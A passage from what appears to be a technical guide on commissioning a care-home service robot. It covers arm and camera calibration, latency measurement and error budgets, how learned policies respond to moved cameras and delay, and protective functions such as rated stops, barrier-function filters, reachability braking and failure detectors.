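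On 60 new poses, calibration reduced the typical (root mean square) error from 1.05 to 0.87 millimetres and the largest error from 1.84 to 1.60. In a separate data set with deliberately offset joints, it reduced the typical error from 3.22 to 0.73 millimetres. How much calibration helps depends on how inaccurate the arm was beforehand. The acceptance record should give the error on poses that were not used in the fit, because a model with 19 adjustable parameters will closely match the data it was fitted to.

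Robots can be calibrated with cheaper equipment than a laser tracker, which few care homes have. *A novel step-by-step procedure for the kinematic calibration of robots* (2025) uses a wire that unreels from a drum as the arm moves away. The automated procedure took about 45 minutes and cut the mean discrepancy between repeated distance measurements by 84%. Most of the original error came from joint offsets. *Humanoid Robot Whole-body Geometric Calibration with Embedded Sensors and a Single Plane* (2025) used only the robot's own sensors and a flat surface, and reduced the average height error from 9.2 to 2.9 millimetres.

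### Mass, friction and motor response

Arms also bend under their own weight, expand when warm and have imperfect gears. *A Unified Calibration Framework for High-Accuracy Articulated Robot Kinematics* (Tobuschat, Duenser and colleagues, 2026) models all three effects on a large industrial arm. The mean error was 0.027 millimetres, compared with 0.102 when only geometry was modelled. A robot doesn't need that accuracy to hand someone a cup of tea, but the method also shows what can't be learned about a robot from position data.

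The team modeled each joint as a spring, so the sag at a joint depends on the mass it carries multiplied by how easily it bends. If every mass doubles and every joint becomes twice as stiff, the arm sags as before. Position measurements cannot separate mass from stiffness, so the team had to assume a value for one mass. A model can therefore predict positions very well with the wrong masses, but contact forces estimated from those masses would be wrong. To find the real masses, a technician needs torque readings or a load of known weight. The data also contain no information about the base joint's stiffness, because that joint turns about a vertical axis and gravity puts no load on it in its direction of rotation.

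Friction is easier to isolate. The technician turns each joint slowly through the same angles in both directions. At a given angle, gravity's torque is the same in both directions but friction's torque reverses, so friction is half the difference between the two motor torques.

For motor response, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-VLA V2*, use the model

q₍ₖ₊₁₎ = a·qₖ + (1 − a)·yₖ, with a = exp(−h/τ)

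where qₖ is the joint's position at step k, yₖ is the commanded position, h is the length of a step and τ is the response time. After a sudden change of command, the joint covers 63% of the distance in time τ. When the command moves steadily, the joint trails it by roughly its speed times τ. On their lightweight arm the lag was 150 milliseconds, so a gripper moving at 0.3 metres per second would trail by 4.5 centimetres. They compensate by exaggerating the commands. A team that copies this must make sure that the safety filter checks the motion the exaggerated commands will cause.

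### Camera lens and depth

A camera's intrinsics are its focal length, optical centre and lens distortion, which are used to convert a pixel into a direction in space. To measure them, a technician photographs a printed grid of known spacing from many angles. Software fits a camera model to the photographs and reports the reprojection error, which is the average distance in pixels between where the grid corners appear and where the model places them. With a focal length of 600 pixels, an error of half a pixel shifts a point 1 metre away by about 0.8 millimetres.

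Depth cameras also measure distance, and their errors are often larger. The software finds a point as p = D·K⁻¹[u, v, 1]ᵀ, where u and v locate the pixel, K holds the intrinsics and D is the measured depth. An error in D moves the point along the line of sight. In *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) note that ordinary depth cameras return gaps, or plausible but misplaced surfaces, around transparent, reflective and thin objects. Policies that relied on depth performed much worse under such errors, and training them on similarly corrupted images recovered only part of the lost performance. A pair of glasses is transparent, reflective and thin, so the care home's depth check should use real glasses as well as a flat board at a measured distance.

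### Camera-to-arm calibration

The robot also needs the camera's position and orientation relative to the arm, which engineers call the hand-eye transformation. For a camera on the wrist, the usual method solves the equation AX = XB. *Robotic Arm-Based Spectral Sensing for Strawberry Positioning and Non-Destructive Sweetness Measurement* (2026) defines A as the wrist's movement between two poses, B as the camera's matching movement, and X as the unknown transformation between the wrist and the camera.

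Suppose the wrist moves while the camera mounted on it views a fixed grid. The joint sensors give the wrist's movement, A, and the change in the grid's appearance gives the camera's movement, B. The unknown, X, is the camera's pose relative to the wrist. Starting from the wrist's first pose, we can reach the camera's second pose by following the wrist's movement and then stepping across to the camera (AX), or by stepping across first and then following the camera's movement (XB). Only the correct X makes AX equal XB for every movement. To find it, the technician needs at least two movements, with rotations about different axes. Common sources of error include too little variety in the poses, sensor noise and poor detection of the grid.

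The true X, the camera's pose relative to the robot, is hard to measure directly because the camera's optical centre is inside its housing. Researchers therefore judge calibrations by their consistency or by how well the robot performs. *PlaneHEC* (2025) reports an error of 3.35 millimetres with a camera whose own depth error was 10 millimetres. *3D Hand-Eye Calibration for Collaborative Robot Arm* (2025) uses the robot's base as the reference instead of a grid, and reports mean errors of 1.29 millimetres and 0.39 degrees over 30 poses per arm, with 30 scans per pose. For the acceptance record, a touch test is more convincing than either kind of figure. The camera locates a small target, the arm moves a pointer to it, and a technician measures the gap.

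### Force sensors and clocks

A technician checks a force and torque sensor by hanging certified weights from the gripper in several orientations and comparing the readings with the known loads. The software must also subtract the gripper's own weight. If the stored value for the gripper's mass is 100 grams too low, the readings include about 1 newton of false pull, and the direction of this error changes as the wrist turns. A gripper set to let go of a cup at a pull of 5 newtons might then release it at 4 in one pose and at 6 in another.

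Cameras, joint sensors and computers often keep separate clocks. If the camera's clock is 20 milliseconds off, the software pairs each image with the wrong joint angles, and an arm moving at half a metre per second appears 1 centimetre from its true position. Engineers can check the timing with a light that one clock switches on and off in view of every camera. They then record the remaining offset between the clocks at the start and again after several hours.

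*A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) had to compare three independent clocks to measure the delays in a small self-driving vehicle. The median delay from image to motor command was 59.5 milliseconds. The neural network took only 2.5 milliseconds of that, so a faster network would have barely shortened the delay.

### Delay from image to movement

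*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) defines latency as the time from capturing a measurement to the resulting command taking effect, and jitter as the variation in that time. A team has to measure both on the robot, because the frame rate on a camera's data sheet does not include the motor's lag.

Yang, Hu and colleagues found a cheap way to measure the delays in a robot's camera and arm. They timed the camera by filming a strip of lights driven by the computer's clock. They timed the arm by having it sway in a smooth, regular pattern beside a screen with three bars showing the current time, the position the robot reported and the position the computer had commanded. A phone that records 120 frames a second can capture all of this, and the time shift between the recorded waves gives each delay to within about 5 milliseconds. Wu, Shen and colleagues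 (2026) made similar measurements on another robot in *Toward Real-Time VLAs*.

| Source of delay | Yang, Hu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to camera timestamp | 55 ms | 17.7 ms |
| Timestamp to arrival at the computer | 33 ms | 32.8 ms |
| Joint position to report | 50 ms | 26.4 ms |
| Command to movement | 150 ms | 15.3 ms |

Both teams used RealSense cameras, but their arms' response times differ by a factor of ten, so delays measured on one robot are a poor guide to another's. On the first robot, the two camera delays and the motor lag total 238 milliseconds, excluding the policy's computation time. On the second, they total 66 milliseconds, and the policy adds another 62.

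The acceptance record should give the longest delays as well as the median. The small vehicle's delay was usually about 60 milliseconds, but reported values were as high as 308 milliseconds.

### An acceptance record and an error budget

A record for the care-home robot might contain the following illustrative limits, along with the date, room temperature, serial numbers, software version and signer's name.

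| Item | Reference | Accept if |
|---|---|---|
| Arm position | Laser tracker or draw-wire, 60 new poses | Largest error under 2 mm |
| Camera lens | Printed grid | Reprojection error under 0.5 pixels |
| Depth | Flat board, plus real cups and glasses | Error under 10 mm at 1 m |
| Camera-to-arm | Repeated calibration, then a touch test | Under 0.5° and 2 mm |
| Force | Certified weights in six orientations | Error under 0.5 N |
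| Clocks | Flashing light | Offset under 5 ms |
| Image to movement | Filmed sway test, plus logged computing time | Under 250 ms in 99% of cycles |

An error budget adds up the errors these limits allow to check whether the total is acceptable. Suppose the cup has to arrive within 40 millimetres of its target for a resident to grasp it. A camera rotated by 0.5 degrees displaces a point 1 metre away by 1,000 × tan(0.5°), or about 9 millimetres. Camera position error adds 2 millimetres, depth error 10 and arm error 2. If the resident's hand drifts at 5 centimetres per second, a delay of 250 milliseconds adds another 12.5 millimetres. The total is about 35 millimetres, just within the tolerance.

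Engineers often combine independent errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 18 millimetres here. That figure describes a typical robot out of many. On this robot, the camera's rotation error is the same at every handover and may well be in the same direction as the arm's error, so the plain sum is the safer figure for acceptance.

If she reaches for the cup at 20 centimetres per second, the timing error grows to 50 millimetres and the total error to 73, or 52 by the more lenient formula. Better camera calibration can't fix this, because the timing error alone exceeds the tolerance. The robot could instead stop short and let her take the cup from a stationary gripper.

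### How policies respond to a moved camera

The budget applies to software that calculates positions explicitly, such as a safety filter. A VLA usually goes straight from pixels to actions, so its training recordings determine how it links a place in the image to an arm movement. It can also correct itself as it moves, because each new image shows the remaining gap between gripper and cup.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested what happens when that link breaks. They trained π0.5, a widely used VLA, on four table-top tasks with 50 demonstrations each, all from one camera position and one robot position. They ran 80 trials per condition on a real arm. Success was 92.5% with nothing moved and 60% after they moved the camera's tripod. It was 40% after they shifted the table and camera together by about 10 centimetres, which is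 equivalent to moving the robot's base, and 30% with both changes. In the task of putting toast into a toaster, the robot reached for the slot's old position in almost every trial after the base shift.

Recalibration recovered most of the loss. A version of the policy that corrected its images and movements using newly measured positions averaged 85% across the three shifted conditions, compared with 43% for the ordinary policy.

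The care-home robot carries its own cameras, so the tripod result applies most directly to a bent camera bracket. When the base parks a little to one side, the cameras and arm move together, so the 40% figure doesn't apply to parking errors. The robot still needs training from many parking positions.

*VersaCamVLA* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop on a two-armed robot. Over three tasks with 20 trials each, π0.5 succeeded 41.7% of the time with the cameras in their training positions and 13.3% with them in new positions.

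Small errors can be harmless. In simulation, Li and colleagues found that moving the camera by up to 5 centimetres and 5 degrees per axis did not reduce the success rate of a publicly released version of π0.5, while moving it by up to 10 centimetres and 10 degrees cut success from 96% to 82.5%. They also fed false values for the base's rotation into the software that converts the policy's inputs and outputs. Success stayed between 89% and 93% with errors of up to 4 degrees. They attribute this to the policy using the images to correct itself.

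Han and colleagues ran a comparable test on their own policy, which takes the camera positions as an input. Simulated errors of about 50 millimetres and 5 degrees per axis lowered success only from 52.6% to 50.4%. The test changed only the numbers describing the cameras and left the cameras in place. The policy also received its usual images by a separate route, so it could probably manage without those numbers. Knocking a camera changes the images themselves, so the results for moved cameras are a better guide to its effect.

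### How policies respond to delay

Delay matters most when the target moves. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VLALagBench*, added controlled delays to three VLAs in simulation, with 200 runs per setting. When a plate moved at 10 centimetres per second, a 100-millisecond delay cut π0.5's success rate at placing a bowl on it from 71.5% to 40.5%. The bowl had to land within 3 centimetres of the plate's centre, which left little margin for errors caused by outdated observations. Success at picking up a bowl from a support moving at the same speed fell less, from 86.5% to 74%. When the target barely moved, even a 200-millisecond delay lowered success by only a few percentage points.

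They found that delay acts much like a faster target. To predict success at a given speed, they multiply the speed by

λ = 1 + a·(s − s₀)/s₀ + b·(I/H)

and look up the success rate at that higher speed without delay. Here s is the average age of the image behind each action, s₀ is that age with no added delay, I is the number of control steps the robot spends waiting, and H is the number of actions it executes between waits. The constants a and b depend on the policy and task. For π0.5 setting down the bowl, they are 0.33 and 0.32. A delay of 100 milliseconds doubles the average image age from two control steps to four and adds two waiting steps for every five actions, so λ = 1 + 0.33 + 0.32 × 0.4 ≈ 1.46. The plate moving at 10 centimetres per second becomes as hard to hit as one moving at nearly 15. The formula's typical error for π0.5 was 5.7 percentage points, but it fitted another policy,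 GR00T N1.7, less well.

A small test on a real arm showed the same pattern. Every run with a stationary target succeeded, whatever the delay. When a small bag moved at 2 centimetres per second, raising the delay from 267 to 467 milliseconds cut successful pick-ups from three in five to none.

*vla.cpp* (2026) seems to contradict this, reporting that GR00T N1.7 still succeeded in 9 or 10 of 10 attempts at a task for ALOHA, a two-armed robot, with added delays of up to 2 seconds. But ten attempts are too few to rule out a sizeable drop, and a robot that waits for each new set of actions loses only time if nothing else moves. The same work ran a policy on several kinds of computing hardware, and success ranged from 12 to 15 out of 20, a spread that chance could easily produce.

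The robot's behavior during the delay also matters. In simulations for *Homeward* (2026), unmodified policies lost between 15 and 48 percentage points when they acted on observations a quarter of a second old without pausing. They planned from positions the arm had already left and repeated movements it had already made. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025), an extra 100 milliseconds of delay made a real robot oscillate so badly under some execution methods that it triggered its protective stop. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy that ran smoothly with about 40 milliseconds of total delay but jittered and performed much worse when computing time alone rose from 5 to 60 milliseconds. A commissioning team should therefore test the robot at the longest delay the team will accept.

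### Does varied training data make calibration unnecessary?

Some developers hope that a policy trained on enough camera positions will work from any of them. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) goes further and presents a "calibration-free" policy that estimates the camera-to-arm transformation from the image.

Varied data clearly helps. Li and colleagues report that one policy scored 56.4% on a simulated benchmark of moved cameras without varied training data, while a version trained on 20,000 varied recordings scored 92.8%. But the benefit may be limited to the kinds of variation in the data, and tests from familiar camera positions won't reveal that limit. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) compared two training methods on a real robot and found 80 and 79 successes in 90 runs from cameras used in training. The methods differed only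 when the researchers moved the camera to three new positions.

Correcting for a moved camera helped even a policy trained on images that imitate such moves. In simulation, Li and colleagues found that this training raised average success under camera shifts from 74% to 81%, and that success reached 87% when the robot also measured and corrected the shift. They also report that when the camera had turned by 15 degrees, the estimate of the transformation by the policy in *From Fixed to Free Cameras* was off by 9 degrees, an error of about 16 centimetres at a distance of 1 metre. Li and colleagues are promoting a rival method, but others could check the figure by turning a robot's camera through a measured angle.

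The paper's own method recalibrates automatically after the camera moves, but it relies on an initial calibration, a reference image of the empty table and accurate joint angles.

More importantly, these experiments only count completed tasks. If someone knocks the camera by 5 degrees, a policy that can find the cup from any angle may still succeed while the safety filter misplaces a resident's head by 9 centimetres. Varied data can justify loosening the limits that protect task success, but not those that the protective functions depend on.

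### Drift and when to recalibrate

Calibration goes out of date. Gears wear and loosen, and changing friction alters how the motors respond. Heat lengthens the links, but a 40-centimetre aluminium link grows by only about 0.1 millimetres when it warms by 10 degrees. A plastic camera bracket that softens beside a warm motor could matter far more. Knocks are probably the main danger in a lounge full of walking frames, because a single knock can suddenly turn a camera by several degrees.

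The care-home robot could check its calibration every night on its dock. It would hold its gripper in a fixed pose in front of a printed marker on the wall, photograph both, and compare the image with one taken on commissioning day. If both the gripper and the marker have shifted, the camera has probably moved. If only the gripper has shifted, a joint offset has probably changed. If only the marker has shifted, the robot has docked crookedly.

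The alarm threshold has to be larger than the check's noise and smaller than the error the budget allows. Li and colleagues found that repeated camera-to-arm calibrations agreed to about 1.8 millimetres and 0.3 degrees. If 0.3 degrees is the standard deviation of one check, a single check can't reliably distinguish a 0.5-degree error from none. Averaging nine independent checks reduces the noise to 0.1 degrees. If the nine checks are run every night with a threshold of 0.3 degrees, a sound robot would raise a false alarm about once a year, and a camera that was 0.5 degrees off would go undetected on about one night in 44. The nine checks should use different arm poses, because nine copies of the same picture would share the same error.

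Automatic checks also miss errors. Li and colleagues reject an estimate if it implies that the robot's base has risen or tilted by more than 2 centimetres or 2 degrees, since a base cannot leave the floor. In 240 simulated starts, their checks caught 23 of 41 badly wrong estimates and also rejected 9 good ones. Ten of the 18 they missed were errors of 11 to 16 centimetres along a bare table, which involve no rise or tilt. Software that corrects for a moved camera without reporting it can also hide a bracket that is working loose, so the robot should log every correction and call for a technician when the corrections grow.

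Whatever the nightly figures show, the robot should be checked after a collision, a fall, a new motor, camera or gripper, or a software update that could change the timing. Whether earlier trial results still count after such a change is part of the release decision. Delay should be checked separately because it can change with the network or the computer's workload. *STDArm* (2025) re-estimates it before every mission. The arm tries to hold a red marker still while its base moves, and the software tests different assumed delays to find the one that minimizes the marker's movement.

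## Protective functions that work even when the policy is wrong

Calibration does not stop a bad command, so before testers or residents come within reach, the commissioning team has to show that something other than the policy will stop or restrain the robot.

### How engineers rate a safety function

A safety function is a protective action that engineers rate for reliability under a functional safety standard. On the care-home robot, a safety function might stop the arm and the base whenever a laser scanner detects something within the stopping distance. The rating counts only dangerous failures, which leave the robot moving when it should stop. A scanner fault that stops the robot unnecessarily annoys the staff but doesn't affect the rating.

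The machinery standard ISO 13849-1 has five performance levels (PLs), from a to e, each covering a range of dangerous failures per hour. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, uses safety integrity levels (SILs) from 1 to 4. Machine builders can use either scale because a third standard, IEC 62061, adapts IEC 61508 to machinery, according to ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association. The table takes its PL ranges from Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)* and adds the corresponding SILs.

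| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to a dangerous failure at the upper limit, running non-stop | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 years | None |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years | 3 |

PL d is a common target for robots. At the highest failure rate it allows, a thousand care-home robots running 12 hours a day would together have about four dangerous failures a year. A failure would hurt someone only if a person needed the stop before a self-test or a technician found the fault.

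To calculate the rate, an engineer starts with data on how often each part fails dangerously, then adjusts for self-tests and backup parts. Suppose the relay that cuts motor power fails by sticking closed once in a million hours. A second relay in series helps, but some causes, such as overheating or a bad batch, disable both. If these shared causes account for a tenth of the failures, the pair fails about once in ten million hours. The level also depends on the quality of the software and on measures against design mistakes. DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017), a guide from the German accident insurers, discusses both alongside the hardware. DGUV also notes that the revised ISO 13849-1 covers functions needed more than once a year and refers engineers to IEC 61508 for rarer ones. A protective stop in a busy lounge will act far more often than once a year.

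### Why a neural network doesn't fit the scale

Industrial safety standards expect a protective function to respond the same way every time, but AI perception is right only with some probability, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*.

A relay fails because it wears out, so its manufacturer can switch a batch of them until they stick and measure a failure rate that applies to any machine that uses them in a similar way. A network fails whenever it receives the wrong sort of input rather than through wear, so its failure rate per hour depends on who is in the room. With 60 approaches in a 12-hour day, the learned detector that misses one person in a thousand has 0.005 dangerous failures an hour, which is 50 times the upper limit for PL a and 5,000 times the limit for PL d. If the resident under the blanket started ordering more tea,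 the rate would rise without any change to the robot.

A second network adds little of the protection that a second relay does, because the two networks would tend to make the same mistakes. A team would also struggle to show by testing that the failure rate is as low as PL d requires, because that would take millions of hours without a failure.

Huang and colleagues use a language model to translate written safety rules into executable checks, which run on two small computers in parallel. They describe this as a path toward PL d but do not report a certified rating. The second computer protects against a hardware failure, but if the language model mistranslates a rule, both computers apply the same mistake.

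Engineers usually leave the policy unrated and put rated protection around it. The protection has its own sensor, processor and way of stopping the motors, and the policy cannot override it. The protection's rating then depends on scanners, safety controllers and relays, for which engineers have failure data.

### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the standard for machines' electrical equipment, defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop uses the motors to brake the machine, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brakes with the motors but leaves the power on. These categories are unrelated to those in ISO 13849, which describe how a safety circuit responds to faults.

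If the care-home robot makes a category 0 stop, spring-loaded brakes clamp its joints. This works even if all its computers have crashed, but the jolt may spill a cup of water. A category 1 stop is smoother, but the motor controller must keep working for the second or so that braking takes. Designers often add a timer that cuts the power even if the controller fails to brake. A category 2 stop suits a robot that pauses while a resident walks past, as long as a monitor cuts the power if the arm starts to move.

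In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) points out that stopping a robot partway through a physical action can create new risks, and recommends withdrawing its permission to act at random moments and comparing what it does with an approved plan. For the care-home robot, a technician could trigger stops throughout a handover and check whether the gripper ever freezes with someone's fingers caught against the cup.

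### A robot that falls when the power goes off

A two-legged robot keeps its balance by constantly adjusting its joints, so a category 0 stop makes it fall. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens, 2026) calls this problem the "fail-passive gap". Machinery standards treat a machine as safe once it loses power, but a balancing robot is safe only while its computer and motors keep it upright.

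The team used a Unitree G1, a small humanoid, to move 1-inch cubes between two stations in a 3 by 1.5 metre area. A conveyor enclosed most of the area, and a light curtain (a row of invisible beams) guarded the open side. When someone broke a beam or pressed the emergency stop, a safety-rated controller sent a stop command to the robot over a wireless link. Software on the robot then used the balancing policy to bring it to a standstill. The robot also had to stop if the link failed.

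The researchers compared this chain with a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop on ordinary machinery. The reference design has 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour under ISO 13849-1, which comfortably meets PL e. The same parts come to 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ under IEC 62061, about 70% more, so such figures are best read as orders of magnitude. In the reference design, two heavy-duty switches called contactors cut the power and contribute only 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. On the humanoid, an ordinary onboard computer and the manufacturer's balancing policy do the contactors' job. Nobody has established a dangerous-failure rate for either, so the complete chain has no rating.

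The stop was also slow. The light curtain, controller and wireless link together normally took a tenth of a second or less, but the robot then needed 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop moving. Ding and colleagues give a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, based on the link's usual delay of up to 39 milliseconds. If a message took the full 192 milliseconds that the system allows before declaring the link lost, the total would be nearly 1.3 seconds.

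In tests that cut communication in four ways, three times each, the robot came to a stable stand within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve successes are weak evidence about rare falls. The outcome also depends on where the robot is in its stride. If one foot is in the air, the robot has to finish the step before it can stand still, and stopping too abruptly can make it fall.

Ding and colleagues built the external chain from certified components, but they do not claim that the whole system meets PL e or SIL 3. They have not yet calculated the chain's failure rate for this installation or measured stopping distance across a range of walking speeds. They say only tentatively that the robot's halt resembles a category 1 stop.

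A wheeled robot with brakes on its arm can lose power and stay where it is, so its manufacturer can offer a safety-rated stop that doesn't depend on any learned model. This is a strong argument for using wheeled robots in care homes.

### Control barrier functions

A rated stop is reliable, but it halts the robot completely. A safety filter can make smaller corrections earlier. Engineers often build one with a control barrier function, h(x), which measures how far the robot is from breaking a limit. It is positive inside the safe region and zero at the boundary.

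In every control cycle, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_π‖² over u, subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)

Here x is the state, which includes the positions of the robot and the person. The policy's proposed command is u_π, and u is the command the filter sends to the motors. f(x) describes how the state changes without a command, and g(x) describes how a command changes it. The gradient ∇h(x) converts these changes into a change in the margin, so the left side of the constraint is the rate at which the margin changes. The positive constant α sets how quickly the margin may shrink. The filter therefore picks the command closest to the policy's that doesn't shrink the margin faster than the constraint allows.

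Suppose the gripper must stay at least 30 centimetres from a resident's face. If d is the distance in metres, the margin is h = d − 0.3. While the resident sits still, the margin shrinks at the gripper's approach speed, so with α = 1 per second the constraint limits that speed to d − 0.3 metres per second. The limit is 0.5 metres per second at 80 centimetres and 0.1 at 40 centimetres. If the policy commands 0.3 at 40 centimetres, the filter reduces it to 0.1, but it leaves a command of 0.05 unchanged. If the resident leans in at 0.2 metres per second at that distance, the limit becomes −0.1, so the arm backs away.

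The mathematics guarantees that a robot that starts inside the safe region stays there, unless the software gets the face's position wrong, the motors respond late, or no command satisfies the constraint. Thumm and Althoff, in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, raise two similar objections to a related filter that also solves an optimisation problem. The filter is correct only if the solver finds an exact answer in time, and constraints for unpredictable human movements are hard to write.

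### Switching to a fallback controller

Another approach is to run the learned policy while it performs well and switch to a simpler controller when it doesn't. Engineers can analyse the simpler controller mathematically, but not the policy. *Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control* (2025) describes such a system for a wheeled robot.

A monitor measures the tracking error, the difference between the commanded and actual motion. While the neural network is in control, the error has to stay within ±(0.02e^(−0.35t) + 0.02), where t is time in seconds. This band starts at ±0.04 and quickly narrows to about ±0.02. If the error leaves the band, the monitor switches to a controller with a proof of stability. The switch latches, which prevents the robot from alternating rapidly between the two controllers. The fallback has a wider band, ±(0.06e^(−0.03t) + 0.04), and if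 the disturbance is too strong for the fallback, a higher-level monitor shuts the robot down. In one test, an external disturbance 82 seconds into the run pushed the error past the first limit and triggered the switch.

*Robust Deep Learning Control with Guaranteed Performance for Safe and Reliable Robotization* (2025) applies the same two layers to heavy machinery. It cites ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, for the idea of monitoring an AI controller with supervisory functions.

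The proof covers only how closely the wheels follow their commands. A robot that exactly follows a command to drive into someone's walking frame has no tracking error. To protect people, the monitor has to check something about them, and it has to switch to the fallback controller early enough to avoid harm. Even a stable controller may be too late if it takes over when the robot is 5 centimetres from someone's shin.

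### Braking before a person can get there

Reachability analysis deals with both problems. It calculates every place a person could occupy by a given time and lets the robot move only if it can stop before entering any of them. Thumm and Althoff do this for a robot arm in steps of 4 milliseconds.

1. The software takes the measured positions of the person's joints and adds the largest possible measurement error.
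2. It assumes that no part of the body moves faster than 2 metres per second. If the robot needs 0.3 seconds to stop, a hand could be anywhere within 60 centimetres of its measured position, plus the error.
3. It plans the next short piece of the robot's motion, followed by a braking manoeuvre that ends in a full stop.
4. It wraps the robot's links and the person's possible positions in capsules (cylinders with rounded ends) and checks whether any of them overlap before the robot has stopped.
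5. If none overlap, the robot carries out the next piece. Otherwise it carries out the braking manoeuvre that passed the check in the previous step.

The robot starts at rest and always has a checked way to stop, so by induction it is never moving when it touches someone. This proof doesn't depend on the policy, so the policy can propose any action. Each check takes 0.5 milliseconds on average.

The maximum speed assumed for people matters a great deal. Beckert, Pereira and Althoff, in *Online verification of multiple safety criteria for a robot trajectory*, use 1.6 metres per second, taken from the same standard as Thumm and Althoff's figure of 2. They add a weaker guarantee for when someone moves unexpectedly, which allows the robot to be moving at contact, but only below a set speed. A care home needs something like this because residents fall, and a falling head passes 2 metres per second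 after dropping about 20 centimetres. Beckert and colleagues' model of unexpected movement covers movements found where people and robots share a space, which may not include falls.

### PACS, a braking filter for diffusion policies

Many learned policies are diffusion policies, which start from random numbers and refine them into a sequence of actions. They learn by imitating recordings, which seldom show a filter pushing the arm aside. After such a push, the policy receives images unlike any in its training and may not recover.

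Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, designed a filter called PACS to avoid this. It turns the policy's whole action sequence into a smooth path, applies the reachability check along it and keeps the arm on that path, slowing or stopping it when necessary. The policy in their real-world tests received images and joint angles but no speeds, so its inputs were much the same whether the arm moved slowly or fast.

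The tests of the PACS filter used a real arm and three tasks: sorting blocks next to a person's moving hands, taking blocks from a hand, and putting a fork into a mouth. The mouth was a hole in a printed face, except in a short demonstration with a real person. Over four combinations of task and policy, with 30 runs each, average success was 79% without the filter and 80% with it. The unfiltered policies broke the safety constraints in every run, for 56% of the time on average, and the filtered ones never did. The paper defines a constraint as broken when a harmful contact is possible, so the 56% does not measure how often the arm hit anyone.

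On the sorting task, PACS succeeded in 80% of runs and a control barrier function in 43%. The gap was wider in simulation, where the researchers ran 100 trials of each of three tasks. PACS, set to stop before any contact, averaged 69% success, while the barrier function averaged 4%. Braking reduced success very little, since the same system averaged 70% with the filter switched off. A conventional controller with no protection averaged 91%, so translating the policy's actions into smooth joint movements reduced success much more than braking did. Most of that reduction came from one task, where success fell from 74% to 34%, and the real-world results show no comparable drop.

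These results favour braking over swerving for a policy trained without a filter. Training the policy on recordings that include the filter's pushes might narrow the gap. Braking also can't move the arm away from someone who is falling onto it.

The proof assumes that the system measures the positions of people and objects within a known error, that those people and objects do not exceed stated speeds and accelerations, and that the arm follows its path within a known tolerance. The first assumption is the hardest to meet in a care home. The filter protects only the people whom the sensors report, so if the detector classifies the woman under the blanket as a cushion, the software does not calculate the positions she could reach. A commissioning team should therefore test the sensing that feeds the filter at least as thoroughly as the filter itself.

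### Learned failure detectors

A different kind of monitor is designed to detect when the policy is about to fail. It might score how unfamiliar the camera images are, or how much the policy's proposed actions vary across repeated runs on the same image. A high score suggests that failure is likely, and the developer has to choose the score at which the robot stops and calls for help.

Conformal prediction can set that threshold. The developer records n successful runs, notes the highest score in each, and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. For a permitted false-alarm rate ε, the threshold is the score in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and ε = 0.05, k is 95. A new successful run under the same conditions as the recorded ones then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th score. This bound holds for any policy and any score, however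 poor. At 60 deliveries a day, it allows an average of at most about three false alarms a day.

This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. Even a detector that produced random scores would satisfy it. The developer can instead calibrate on failed runs, so that the detector catches, say, at least 95% of failures. But that guarantee counts every failure equally, regardless of severity. Suppose 100 deliveries fail, 99 because the robot drops a towel and one because its arm hits a resident. A detector that misses only the collision still catches 99% of the failures.

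An alarm also counts as a detection even if it comes when the cup is already tipping, too late to prevent a spill. The percentage is an average over conditions like those in the recordings, so it doesn't apply to each resident separately or to a new building.

Ding and colleagues mention a learned monitor that predicts whether a humanoid can still stop without falling. They say that it can reduce the remaining risk but does not by itself support a certified rating, because it relies on data. The same applies to failure detectors in general. They are useful for calling staff before a delivery goes wrong, and a team can count how many interventions they save, but the protective stop shouldn't depend on them.

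### Can all the safety sit outside the policy?

The success of these methods suggests an attractive argument.

1. A robot can hurt people only through physical quantities such as its position, speed, force and temperature.
2. Engineers can set limits on these quantities that rule out serious harm and still leave the robot useful.
3. Rated sensors and software that are independent of the policy can tell when the robot is about to break a limit.
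4. The protection can act in time, and its action is safe.

If all four premises are true, the robot is still safe whatever the policy outputs. The team would only need to test whether the policy is useful, and new weights would never require new safety evidence.

The argument is largely sound for collisions between a person and a slow, wheeled robot with a light arm. The fourth premise fails for humanoids because a protective stop can make them fall. The second and third premises fail when the danger depends on what an object is or whom it is for.

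Motion limits that allow a robot to hand someone a spoon also allow it to hand over a knife blade first, because the robot can move the knife just as slowly, with as little force, and stop in the same place. Preventing this requires a system that can recognise a blade and tell which way it points. That system will probably be another neural network, with the rating problems described above.

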